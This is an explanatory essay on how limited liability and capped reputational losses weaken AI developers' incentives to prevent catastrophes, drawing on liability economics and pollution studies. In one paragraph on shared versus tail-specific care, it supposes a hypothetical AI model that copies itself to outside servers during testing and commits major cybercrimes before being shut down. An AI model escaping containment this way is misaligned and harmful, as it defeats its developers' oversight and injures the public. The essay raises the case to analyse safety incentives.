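# Limited reputational penalties and catastrophic harm from AI

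## How reputation and liability are supposed to make firms careful

A company that harms its customers or the public can lose business, pay damages and go bankrupt, but its owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. Economists and lawyers have studied this limit since at least the 1980s, mostly in connection with nuclear power stations, oil spills and toxic products. Legal scholars have since applied the same reasoning to companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because an accident or deliberate misuse might do far more damage than the developer could pay for. They worry that a company that would bear only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe will do too little to prevent one.

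Economists use *care* to mean anything a firm spends or gives up to make harm less likely or less severe. A maker of water heaters might fit a better valve, and an AI developer might test its system, improve security or delay a release. Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, said in the podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that if a developer thinks releasing a system today carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he wants it to wait six months until better tools for inspecting the system exist.

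More care is not always better, because care costs money. By the standard measure, the best level of care minimizes the cost of care plus the expected loss from accidents (probability times size). Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, illustrates this with an accident that would cost its victims 100. If the firm takes no care, the probability of the accident is 15 percent and the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10 percent, for a total cost of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 percent, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best for everyone taken together, even though accidents still happen. But a firm that would lose nothing from the accident would take no care.

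### Reputation as a repeated game

Economists model reputation as a repeated game, in which the same parties deal with each other repeatedly and can respond to what happened before. In each period a firm chooses between careful and cheap production. Customers cannot see the difference when they buy, but they learn of it when the product fails, and then they go elsewhere. The firm therefore has to weigh the money it saves now against the profits it would lose later.

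How much a firm stands to lose depends on its *continuation value*, the present value of the profits it expects if it stays in business. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a firm that expects to earn $10 million a year indefinitely has a continuation value of $10 million divided by 0.05, or $200 million. Suppose the firm could save $4 million by dropping a safety test, but doing so would add five percentage points to the chance of a failure that drives every customer away. The expected loss is 5 percent of $200 million, or $10 million, which exceeds the saving, so the firm is better off keeping the test. If the same failure would cost the firm only a fifth of its future profit, the expected loss would fall to $2 million and dropping the test would be more profitable.

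A firm's *reputational penalty* is the future profit it loses because customers, staff, lenders or partners trust it less. It excludes fines and damages. In the example, the penalty is $200 million in one version and $40 million in the other.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when reputation alone is enough to make firms keep their promises. They left out courts and assumed that managers place no value on honesty and that when one customer gets a bad product, every customer knows by the next period. Even under those conditions, reputation can fail. In a perfectly competitive market, the price only just covers the cost of good quality, so the firm has no future profit to lose and it cheats. A firm keeps its promises only if it charges enough above cost that the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than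 the one-time gain.

A firm with such a margin easily meets the condition. At 5 percent interest, Klein and Leffler's formula implies that cheating for a year is profitable only if it brings in more than 21 times a year's honest profit. But the ratio is that high because the formula assumes that cheating is always discovered and that every customer then leaves. Klein and Leffler note that the gain from cheating grows if customers talk to each other less, if they forget, or if new customers who don't know the firm's past keep arriving. And if buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, the whole industry loses trade, and the firm at fault bears only part of the loss.

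Reputation can also make firms careful before anything has gone wrong, if customers can judge the risk. Shavell describes a product that costs 10 to make without care and 12 with it, where buyers face expected accident losses of 9 from the careless version and 3 from the careful one. A well-informed buyer compares total costs of 19 and 15 and buys from the careful firm, so no court has to intervene. But if buyers cannot tell one firm's risk from another's, no firm has a reason to spend the extra 2. Shavell doubts that ordinary customers can assess complicated products or numerically small risks.

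### Liability as the second source of discipline

*External harm* is harm to people who neither own a firm nor buy from it. If a petrol tanker crashes and burns down houses beside the road, for example, the residents will have had no say in how carefully the haulage firm trained its drivers. The price of the product does not reflect this harm, and buyers may never hear of it. Accident law is meant to correct this by making the firm pay for the harm.

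Liability is meant to make firms careful under two main rules. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. It therefore bears the full cost of both care and harm, so it does best to choose the level of care that minimizes the total (moderate care, in Shavell's example). Under *negligence*, a firm pays only if it took less care than courts require. If courts require the right level of care, the firm will take that much care to avoid paying for harm.

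American law usually applies negligence between strangers and reserves strict liability for activities such as blasting or transporting nuclear materials. Negligence is harder for courts to apply than strict liability because they have to work out what adequate care would have been. Shavell thinks this is especially hard when safety depends on research. If a firm expects that courts will never learn it had a chance to reduce a risk, it may decide not to pursue that chance, and starting to investigate could itself create the evidence that the chance existed. Strict liability avoids this difficulty, but both rules work as described only if the firm can pay.

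A company often cannot pay all the damages it owes, and company law limits who else has to pay. *Limited liability* means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts, including unpaid damages. The rule exists to help companies raise capital. Large companies need money from many people who take no part in running them, and few of those people would buy shares if one accident at the company could make them lose their homes. Hansmann and Kraakman wrote in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that lawyers generally admit that the rule encourages excessive risk-taking and accept this in exchange for efficient financing. They doubted that this trade-off was a good one when it came to accident victims. A bank that lends to a limited company can charge more interest for the risk of not being repaid, but a bystander never agreed to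 bear the risk and cannot charge for it.

Shareholders still have their investment at stake. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, argue that this gives them a reason to monitor the firm, and that lenders, whom the shareholders' stake protects, are more likely to remain ignorant. But that stake gives shareholders a reason to prevent harm only to the extent that the firm would bear the loss.

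Lawyers call a firm *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay the full damages that a court could order. Some apply the term only to defendants with no assets, but the wider sense, which Shavell (1986) uses in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, is the one that matters for large companies. His model starts from the observation that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, makes the same point about AI developers, whose liability is in effect capped at what they can pay.

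That cap involves two different amounts. The *loss ceiling* is the most that a firm's owners can lose from a failure, roughly what the firm was worth just before it. *Payable assets* are what the victims could collect afterwards, which is the firm's remaining assets plus insurance, minus claims that rank ahead of theirs. In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders are paid first, and accident victims share what is left with the firm's other general creditors. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tended to top out at around $10 billion.

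Payable assets can be much smaller than the loss ceiling, because a firm whose value is mostly expected profits has little left to pay damages with once its customers have gone. For the same reason, the losses from reputation and liability do not simply add up. If a failure has already destroyed the whole $200 million through lost trade, an award of damages takes nothing more from the owners.

### The argument about catastrophic harm

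The case against relying on reputation to prevent an AI catastrophe combines several claims, and each could be right or wrong without the others.

One problem is that the owners' losses are capped. If the failure in the example did $2 billion of damage to other people, the firm's owners would still lose at most $200 million. This matters most for *tail risk*, a small probability of a very large loss. Shavell describes a nuclear plant whose owner could build an extra concrete shell around the reactor core. The shell would limit harm only in an accident bad enough to bankrupt the owner anyway, so the owner has little financial reason to pay for it.

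Another claim is that reputation poorly reflects the risk of rare failures, because it is built from what customers have seen. A firm that takes a small chance of disaster every year will usually have the same spotless record as a firm that does not, and will lose no business until the disaster happens. Delayed harm makes the problem worse. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that many industrial hazards become visible only after years, while American state law commonly lets victims pursue the shareholders of a dissolved company for only three to five years, and only for what those shareholders received from it.

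Reputational penalties also depend on who gets hurt. Customers harmed by a firm can protect themselves by leaving it. Customers who were served well by a product that injured strangers don't have that reason to leave, though some may do so out of conscience or fear that they will be next. On this view, a firm's reputation depends more on harm to its customers than on harm to bystanders, and most victims of an AI catastrophe could be bystanders.

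The argument so far simplifies by treating the company as a single decision-maker. Executives, investors and governments each have their own stakes in the outcome, which may be larger or smaller than the company's.

Competition can raise the cost of care, which a firm weighs against its expected loss. Friedman argues that a developer risks falling behind rivals if it moves money, computing power and time from building capabilities to safety, in a market where arriving first may bring enormous advantages. But the prospect of large profits also raises the developer's continuation value, so it has more to lose from a failure that would put it out of business. It is unclear from theory alone which effect is stronger.

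The argument is weakest where the same precautions prevent both small and large harms. A firm that fears losing customers over everyday failures will take those precautions anyway, which gives the public some protection against catastrophe without any extra incentive. Customers might also punish carelessness before it causes a disaster by reacting to a *near miss*, a failure that does little or no damage but shares its causes with a much larger possible one. The argument's strength therefore depends largely on whether the care that would prevent an AI catastrophe is more like the concrete shell, which is useful only in the extreme case, or like ordinary good engineering.

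The harm, though finite, is often called "unbounded" because nothing ties it to the size of the firm that causes it, so it can exceed the firm's value many times over. As reference points, Friedman uses Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. If victims could somehow collect every dollar of a company worth $1 trillion, they could recover the full cost of the hurricane, and the loss ceiling would hardly matter. For the pandemic, they would recover only one sixteenth of the cost, and the ceiling would leave most of the damage uncompensated.

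Money stops being the right measure once harms are large enough. In his conversation with Filan, Weil distinguished harms too large for any company or insurer to pay for, harms that would leave no working courts in which to sue, and human extinction. Extinction would kill a developer's own staff and owners too, which gives them some reason to be careful. But Weil said that what they stand to lose personally is less than the full loss of eight billion lives and all future civilization.

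## How a limit on losses weakens care

A firm with limited assets has less reason to prevent a very large accident than a firm that could pay for all of it. Shavell worked out how much less in his 1986 model of the judgment-proof problem. In the model, a firm spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm H to other people, and the firm has assets A to pay them with.

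The best level of care for society, x, minimizes x + p(x)·H, the cost of care plus the expected harm, where p(x) is the probability of a harm of size H. Under strict liability, a firm with assets A pays for the whole harm if it can and otherwise loses everything it has, so it minimizes x + p(x)·min(H, A). At the best level for society, the last dollar spent on care prevents a dollar of expected harm. A firm whose assets are less than the harm spends less than this, because it stops when the last dollar saves it a dollar in expected payments. If its assets are a quarter of the harm, it stops while another dollar of care would still prevent about four dollars of expected harm.

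Shavell proves that under strict liability, a firm whose assets are below a certain level takes no care, and that above that level, care rises with assets. A risk-neutral firm (one that considers only average outcomes) takes the best level of care once it has enough assets to pay for the whole harm.

In his accident example from the previous section, the harm was 100, and moderate care, at a cost of 3, lowered its probability from 15 to 10 percent. Moderate care was the best choice for everyone together. But if the firm has assets of only 50, moderate care lowers its expected payment from 7.5 to 5. It would spend 3 to save 2.5, so it takes no care. Moderate care saves the firm more than it costs only if the firm has more than 60 to lose.

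Negligence works better in the same example. The firm with assets of 50 can spend 3 on the required moderate care and avoid liability, or spend nothing and face an expected payment of 7.5. It takes the care, as would any firm with assets above 20. Shavell shows that, in general, firms under negligence start taking the right level of care when their assets are still well short of the harm. This is because taking the required care removes the obligation to pay, whereas under strict liability it only lowers the chance of having to pay.

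Limited assets also affect whether a firm takes up a dangerous activity. Under strict liability, the firm goes ahead if its profit exceeds the cost of care plus its expected liability, x + p(x)·A. It does so even when its profit is less than the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)·H, and the activity therefore does more harm than good. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. A negligence rule does not correct this, because a firm that meets the required standard pays for none of the accidents that still happen. For an AI developer, the comparable decision is whether to build a dangerous system at all.

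A firm could make up for its lack of assets by buying insurance, but it has little reason to. If a firm with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral firm in this position buys no cover. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) examines laws that would require it to buy cover, which a later section discusses.

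### Putting the firm's whole value at stake

Shavell's A is what the firm could pay, but its owners can lose more than that. Suppose a company has $100 billion in cash and equipment but is worth $1.5 trillion because investors expect large profits. If an accident puts it out of business, the owners lose the expected profits too. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes this correction to the judgment-proof model, drawing on work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. Trout, of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, calls the result a "survival motive". In analyzing a firm's incentives, V, the whole value of the firm, should therefore replace A as its loss ceiling.

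This ceiling is the most the owners can lose, which may exceed what the company can pay. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, imagines an AI company worth $800 billion and an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. Eliminating that chance is worth $500 million to society. Baker assumes that a $400 billion bill would bankrupt the company, and so values prevention at only $40 million to the company. But bankruptcy would cost the owners the full $800 billion, so prevention is worth $80 million to them, which is still less than a sixth of its value to society.

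Using V also lets the model include reputation, because lost trade and damages both reduce V. Suppose a failure drives away customers who account for 60 percent of the $1.5 trillion company's value. The owners lose $900 billion, which leaves $600 billion for the courts to take. Any damages beyond that cost the owners nothing. If damages take the full $1.5 trillion first, the owners have nothing more to lose when customers leave.

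### What a capped firm will pay for

Suppose this company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $15 trillion of harm to other people. A precaution that costs $20 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. Each year it would prevent an expected $75 billion of harm to society, which is 0.5 percent of $15 trillion. The owners would lose $1.5 trillion in a catastrophe, so the precaution would save them only 0.5 percent of that, or $7.5 billion a year, in expected losses. The company therefore would not buy it, although the benefit to society is almost four times the cost.

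The company values any reduction in probability at a tenth of what it is worth to society, because V is a tenth of H. A measure that achieved the same reduction for $5 billion would still be worth buying for the owners' sake alone, so the loss ceiling would do no damage. But because of the ceiling, the company won't buy that reduction if it costs between $7.5 billion and $75 billion, even though it would be worth the price to society.

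Negligence could widen the range, as it did in Shavell's model, but only if a company that a court finds careful also keeps enough of its customers. Under strict liability, a company would decline a precaution that costs $10 billion and again halves the probability, since it saves only $7.5 billion. Under negligence, if courts require the precaution, a careful company spends $10 billion and owes no damages, while a careless one faces an expected loss of 1 percent of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. So the company takes care, provided its customers would stay after a catastrophe if a court found it had been careful. If they would all leave anyway, the careful company bears the $10 billion plus an expected loss of $7.5 billion, which is more than the $15 billion it would risk by being careless. On these numbers, negligence leads the company to take care only if it would keep at least a third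 of its value after a catastrophe for which a court found it blameless.

A precaution can also limit the harm without making the catastrophe less likely. Suppose a precaution would halve the damage, from $15 trillion to $7.5 trillion. Society would gain $75 billion a year, as before, but the company would gain nothing, because the catastrophe would cost it $1.5 trillion either way.

Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, study this difference using the example of a ship. Better navigation equipment makes a shipwreck less likely, whereas lifeboats reduce the loss of life once the ship is sinking. They find that limited assets lead a firm to buy too little navigation equipment, but that it buys either enough lifeboats to bring the harm down to an amount it can pay or none at all, since any number in between would cost money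 without reducing what it pays in damages.

Even a measure that would bring the harm below the ceiling may cost the firm more than it saves. If the probability of an accident is fixed at p and the measure costs c, the shipowner gains from buying it only if the firm's assets are at least the remaining harm plus c/p. The same condition applies to the AI company, with V in place of assets. An AI developer's version of lifeboats might be a way to shut down every copy of a system after it has begun to do damage. Suppose such a measure would reduce the harm from $15 trillion to $1.2 trillion. If it costs $2 billion a year, the company buys it, because its total expected cost is $14 billion a year, compared with $15 billion if it does nothing. If the measure costs $5 billion a year, the total is $17 billion and the company does not buy it, though it would prevent $138 billion of expected harm annually.

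Dari Mattiacci and de Geest also find that a firm without lifeboats may spend more than the best amount on navigation. It has more to lose from each accident than it would with lifeboats, so it works harder to avoid one. Heavy spending on preventing accidents is therefore poor evidence that a firm has prepared to limit the damage if one happens.

In the examples so far, the firm decides only whether to take a single precaution. More often a firm can choose how much to spend, and the first measures it takes reduce risk the most. Its spending therefore falls short by less than its incentive does. Baker gives a version in which each additional dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. With its $40 million stake, his hypothetical company has 8 percent of the right incentive. It would spend $13.3 million on care, which is 38 percent of the $35.2 million that would be best for society.

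At the company's level of spending, the remaining expected damage is about $109 million, or 12.5 times the $8.7 million that remains at society's preferred level. The $5 trillion harm exceeds the $400 billion stake by the same ratio. (Baker's figure of $122 million for the company's level seems to include the company's spending.) The company's spending removes about four-fifths of the avoidable risk, but another $22 million would prevent a further $100 million of expected damage.

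### How large the stake must be

The same arithmetic also shows how much a firm must stand to lose before it will take a given precaution. If a measure costs $20 billion and lowers the annual probability of a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, the firm must stand to lose $20 billion divided by 0.005, or $4 trillion. *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) builds this condition into a model of a business that runs for many years and occasionally suffers a large loss.

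In their model, a manager runs the business on behalf of someone who can bear the losses, such as a financier, an insurer or society at large. If the manager is careful, losses occur at random at an average rate of λ a year. If the manager skimps on care, the rate rises by Δλ, but the manager gains a private benefit of B a year. Everyone can see the losses, but not how much care the manager took to prevent them. As an example of hidden neglect, Biais and colleagues cite the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City. The chair of the US Chemical Safety Board later said that BP's global management had known of problems with maintenance and spending well before the explosion.

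If each loss costs the manager an amount S, a year of skimping on care brings in B and adds Δλ·S to the manager's expected losses. Care is worthwhile only if S is at least B/Δλ. Under limited liability, nobody can lose more than they have in the business, so the manager's stake must never fall below B/Δλ if care is to remain worthwhile.

For a company deciding whether to skimp, B is the money it would save. If skimping saves $10 billion a year and adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk, the minimum stake is $2 trillion, so a company worth $1.5 trillion has too little at stake. The minimum depends on the saving relative to the added risk, not on the size of the catastrophe. A company may therefore need an enormous stake to take even a cheap precaution against a very unlikely event. For example, skimping that saves $100 million a year and adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk would tempt any company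 worth less than $1 trillion.

Biais and colleagues then work out the best contract, under which the business may have to shrink after bad luck. Each loss reduces the manager's expected future pay by the minimum stake. If what is left would not cover another loss, the threat of punishment no longer works, and the business has to shrink until the remaining stake outweighs the gain from skimping. A manager who starts with one and a half times the minimum has half of it left after a loss, so the business must halve in size. If the manager starts with at least twice the minimum, the business can stay the same size after one loss.

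A manager has more to gain by skimping on care in a larger business. So unless expansion is very cheap, the business invests in growth only after a long enough period without losses, and it pays the manager only after a longer one. Repeated downsizing eventually reduces the business to nothing if it can expand only slowly. If it can expand quickly and losses are rare, it grows without limit, though more slowly than it would if outsiders could observe care directly. Biais and colleagues take this as support for combining rules that tie the size of banks and insurers to their capital with regulation of managers' pay.

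The minimum stake applies to AI developers more easily than the remedy, downsizing, does. Downsizing works in the model because the business shrinks while the manager's promised pay stays the same. A developer's shareholders own the business itself, so halving its operations would roughly halve both what it could save by skimping and what they had to lose, leaving the temptation about as strong as before. Downsizing also requires the business to survive its losses, so that there is a next period in which to punish or reward. A catastrophe that destroys the company allows only one punishment, limited by V.

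### How much expected harm lies above the ceiling

The limit matters less for most accidents than for a harm of $15 trillion, ten times the company's value, because most accidents are much smaller and a company can pay for many of them in full. To allow for this, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest let the size of the harm vary at random. The firm then responds to the average of whichever is smaller, the harm or its assets, and ignores only the part of each harm that exceeds its assets.

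The size of that part depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as they get bigger. A common model for this is the *Pareto distribution*, which statisticians use for quantities such as wealth, where a few very large values account for much of the total. In this distribution, the probability that an accident does more than h of harm is (m/h)^α, where m is the smallest possible harm and α measures how thin the tail is. If α is 2, accidents above ten times a given size are a hundred times rarer than accidents above that size, but if α is 1, they are only ten times rarer.

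The average harm per accident is αm/(α − 1), as long as α is greater than 1. The average harm in excess of V comes from adding up the probabilities of exceeding every level above V, which gives m^α·V^(1−α)/(α − 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the share of expected harm that the firm can ignore:

share above V = (1/α)·(V/m)^(1−α)

With m at $1 billion and V at $1.5 trillion, the share is about 19 percent if α is 1.2, and 66 percent if α is 1.05. The table also covers a thinner tail, a smaller firm, and a version in which no accident can do more than $100 trillion of harm.

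| α | Firm worth $50 billion | Firm worth $1.5 trillion | Firm worth $1.5 trillion, harm of at most $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 38% | 19% | 12% |
| 1.05 | 78% | 66% | 27% |

At α = 1.2, only about one accident in 6,500 causes more than $1.5 trillion of harm, yet the harm above that amount accounts for almost a fifth of all expected harm. The largest figure, 66 percent, falls by more than half when harm is capped at $100 trillion (last column), because with so heavy a tail, much of the average comes from accidents larger than that. Whether to count those accidents depends on whether it makes sense to put a dollar value on them.

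These results weaken the argument that the ceiling reduces care, but only for some precautions. If a measure makes every accident less likely in the same proportion, a company worth $1.5 trillion has 81 percent of the right incentive to adopt it at α = 1.2 and 98 percent at α = 1.5, so the ceiling would be a minor problem. If a measure matters only in accidents that would bankrupt the company anyway, the earlier calculations apply in full. For AI, there is no record of catastrophes from which to estimate α, and a record of small accidents would hardly distinguish 1.2 from 1.05. Yet the ignored share is a fifth at α = 1.2 and two-thirds at α = 1.05.

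### Reasons a firm might take too much care

Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money, so that a careful firm has as much left to pay its victims as a careless one. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, dropped that assumption and found that a firm at risk of bankruptcy may take too much care as well as too little. Suppose a firm spends $1 million of its $100 million on a safety system and then has an accident that takes everything it has left. Its victims receive $99 million instead of $100 million, so they have in effect paid for the safety system.

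*A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) describes this as a discount on care. A dollar of care costs the firm only 1 − p dollars, because with probability p an accident would have taken that dollar anyway. The discount can be large when accidents are common, but at a probability of 1 percent a dollar of care still costs 99 cents, and at 1 in 10,000 it costs 99.99 cents.

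The loss ceiling reduces care, and for catastrophes it is far stronger than Beard's effect. Miceli and Segerson's equations imply that the firm takes too much care only if its remaining assets would cover more than a fraction 1 − p of the harm, where p is the probability of an accident. If p is 1 percent, the assets would have to cover more than 99 percent of the harm. A firm that could pay for only a tenth of the harm would take too much care only if an accident were more than 90 percent likely. Trout, following Shavell, likewise concludes that Beard's effect does little to offset the judgment-proof problem for unlikely disasters.

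Comparing legal rules is also more complicated when care costs money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability then produces more care than negligence, the reverse of Shavell's ranking. Miceli and Segerson find that negligence leads to the right level of care for a wider range of firms. The two findings need not conflict, since strict liability can lead firms to take too much care.

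The survival motive can also produce too much care. If an accident did $1 billion of harm but cost a company $100 billion in lost trade, its owners would lose a hundred times more than the victims and might spend too much on prevention. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, as Trout describes it, care can exceed the best level when accidents are the main threat to the firm's survival. When the main threat is commercial failure, care falls below even what the simple judgment-proof model predicts, because money spent on safety brings bankruptcy closer. A developer that is short of cash and trying to keep up with richer rivals would be in that position. The owners can lose more than the victims only if the harm is smaller than the firm's value, so this overcaution cannot apply directly to a $15 trillion catastrophe. It could help indirectly if the care a firm takes over smaller accidents also prevents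 large ones.

### Care that serves customers as well

A developer has commercial reasons to make its systems reliable, and some of the work this takes probably reduces catastrophic risk too. Customers want a system that follows instructions, writes code without serious bugs and keeps their data secure from intruders. Trout's review of the economic literature finds that market pressure strengthens the incentive for care more when an accident would hurt customers than when it would hurt outsiders. Outsiders still benefit from the work customers demand if that work protects both groups.

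This could overturn the result in the worked example. The $20 billion precaution was worth $7.5 billion to the company as protection against catastrophe. Suppose it also makes the product more reliable, which adds $15 billion a year to profits. The company then gains $22.5 billion by spending $20 billion, so it buys the precaution. It does so mostly to serve its customers, but the public still gets $75 billion of protection. The loss ceiling doesn't prevent this because the company earns the extra profit whether or not a catastrophe happens.

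But the company stops adding such *shared care* when further reliability no longer pays. Customers may be satisfied with a system that fails once in ten thousand uses and unwilling to pay for one that fails half as often. If the next step also costs $20 billion and halves the risk of catastrophe from its original level, but brings in only $5 billion of extra profit, it is worth at most $12.5 billion to the company, so the company doesn't take it. Competition can make the company stop sooner. Trout notes that firms tend to invest too little in safety research when the costs come up front and rivals can use the results. This applies equally to shared care.

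*Tail-specific care* is useful only against catastrophe, and customers give the firm no reason to take it. The concrete shell around Shavell's nuclear reactor is an example, since it produces no extra electricity and makes no difference in a minor accident. Two of Trout's hypothetical AI accidents show how a developer's care might be shared or tail-specific. In one, a coding system introduces a bug into a major technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. The testing that catches ordinary bugs might well catch this one, so the care is at least partly shared. In the other, a model that no customer has used yet copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Keeping the model securely contained during testing may delay the product and does little to improve it.

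Some improvements that please customers could even make a catastrophe worse. A system that gets better at finding security flaws in a customer's software also becomes more useful to someone who wants to attack a hospital or a power company. More reliable performance on long tasks helps criminals as well as honest users. The developer earns the revenue from these improvements, but if misuse does more damage than the company is worth, other people bear the rest of the loss.

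## What firms did when they could not be made to pay

The models in the previous section predict that firms with little to lose will take too little care and will take on work that does more harm than good. Economists have tested these predictions mostly on polluters, because government agencies keep records of spills, toxic waste and abandoned wells for thousands of companies. Comparing rich firms with poor ones proves little, since poor firms may also have older equipment or worse managers. The more convincing studies use changes in the law that affected how much some firms, but not others, stood to lose.

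### Moving dangerous work into small firms

Shavell's model treats a firm's assets as fixed, but in practice a firm can partly choose how much of its wealth victims can reach. Suppose a manufacturer cleans metal parts with a solvent that gives some workers cancer twenty years later. If it does the cleaning itself, those workers can eventually sue a large company. If it hires a small contractor to do the cleaning, the contractor can pay out its profits every year and close before the first diagnosis, leaving no money for the workers to recover.

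Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that firms have the strongest reason to avoid liability by moving risky work into small corporations when the damages are large and the harm takes years to appear. They tested this with a regression analysis of small firms entering the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors.

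This evidence is limited because a count of new firms doesn't show why they appeared. Large companies might have hired small specialists because they were cheaper, or because workplace safety regulation was tightening in the same years. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of unintended pollution releases, gives only partial support. It compares American states before and after they made polluters strictly liable, and finds that the change led to fewer and less severe releases. This result holds only if the analysis allows for the possibility that releases influenced which states adopted the rule. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

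Large companies can also put dangerous work into subsidiaries. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* describes research in which each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. This is a correlation, and companies in dirtier businesses may have other reasons for complicated structures.

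Oil companies often pass the hazard of an ageing well to another company by selling it. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* follows Remnant, a company that in 2015 took over several hundred wells that larger companies had drilled decades earlier. Remnant filed for bankruptcy within four years. Such sales are common enough that researchers and activists call the practice "the playbook". ProPublica estimated from state data that cleaning up wells nationwide would cost $151.3 billion.

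### Protecting parent companies from cleanup costs

A parent company, like any other shareholder, is normally protected from having to pay its subsidiary's debts. Until 1998, American pollution law removed some of this protection in parts of the country. The Superfund law of 1980 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) charge the owners and operators of a toxic site for cleaning it up, even after the site has closed. Some federal appeals courts treated a parent as an operator if it controlled its subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others made the parent pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for example by using the subsidiary to commit fraud.

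In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent was liable only if it had abused the corporate form or had run the polluting facility itself. An average Superfund cleanup costs $43 million. Under the broader tests, a parent whose subsidiary had $10 million in assets could have owed the full $43 million. After the ruling, it would usually lose no more than the $10 million.

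*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in areas where the ruling changed the law with plants in areas where the narrow test already applied. The data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with about half of the plants in each group. The study compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so that a parent's financial troubles or falling demand for a chemical would not distort the result. Over the five years after the ruling, plants in the affected areas released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than they would have if they had followed the other group.

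Akey and Appel found that the affected plants cut back by 15 to 17 percent on changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution. They found no measurable change in output or employment, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. The increase in pollution and the cutback were both concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, which fits the judgment-proof model because a parent's protection from liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay. Investors seem to have expected the parents to gain, since shares in the more exposed parents rose by about 1 percent relative to the market around the time of the oral arguments.

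The main weakness is in the emissions data, which the plants reported themselves. In nearly 85 percent of the observations (each covering one plant, one chemical and one year), the plant released nothing into the ground, so the estimate depends on a minority of cases. Deliberate misreporting is probably not a serious problem, since the EPA penalizes false reports but not high emissions, and its auditors' estimates came within 3 percent of the plants' own in most industries. The data also measure pounds of waste, which may be a poor measure of the harm it did.

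The estimated increase of 5 to 9 percent may seem small for such a large change in liability because it is an average that includes many plants for which little had changed. Most subsidiaries were probably in little danger of insolvency, and the ruling did not change the separate rules on waste disposal at working plants. Firms that escaped all liability and all regulation might behave much worse.

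### Requiring Texas oil producers to post bonds

Texas, by contrast, made it harder for firms to avoid paying. Oil producers are supposed to plug wells they have finished using, so that oil, gas and salt water cannot leak into the groundwater. Plugging earns nothing, and a producer that is about to close can leave the job to the state. Many Texas producers were tiny. In the six years before the rule changed, a fifth had annual revenue below about $27,000, and four-fifths had less than about $1.05 million.

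From March 2002, Texas required every oil and gas producer to post a bond when it renewed its annual licence. A bond is a financial guarantee, usually from an insurer, that pays the state if the producer does not meet its obligations. Insurers priced each bond according to the producer's finances and safety record. Boomhower (2019) studied the rule's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. The state had assigned each producer's renewal month long before, so producers could not choose when the rule first applied to them.

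Many of the smallest firms left the industry. In the paper's online appendix, Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the share of producers leaving in its first year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10 percent. The share rose from 17 percent the year before to 28 percent among the smallest fifth of producers, and stayed at 7 percent among the largest fifth. Most of the small firms' production passed to larger companies with better environmental records, though some expensive production stopped. Boomhower suggests that the production that stopped may have cost society more than it was worth, which is the kind of activity Shavell's model predicts judgment-proof firms will take on.

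The environmental results improved sharply:

| Outcome | Change after the rule |
|---|---|
| Wells abandoned by departing firms, per lease | −65% |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | about −25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active drilling rig | −69% |

Small producers account for the fall in violations. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that large drillers' violations hardly changed. It says the bond reduced violations partly through better practices and partly because the small firms with the worst records stopped drilling for oil.

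The blowout figure is the least certain of the three. Half of the blowout records lack the number needed to match them reliably to a company, so Boomhower had to use statewide totals and could not tell whether small firms caused the fall. He also counts from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, nine months before any producer had to comply. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, he estimates a fall of 51 percent, with a wide margin of error. The list of abandoned wells is also incomplete, because it omits those that Texas has since plugged. This would bias the result only if the state had favoured plugging wells from before or after the change, and Boomhower sees no reason to think it did.

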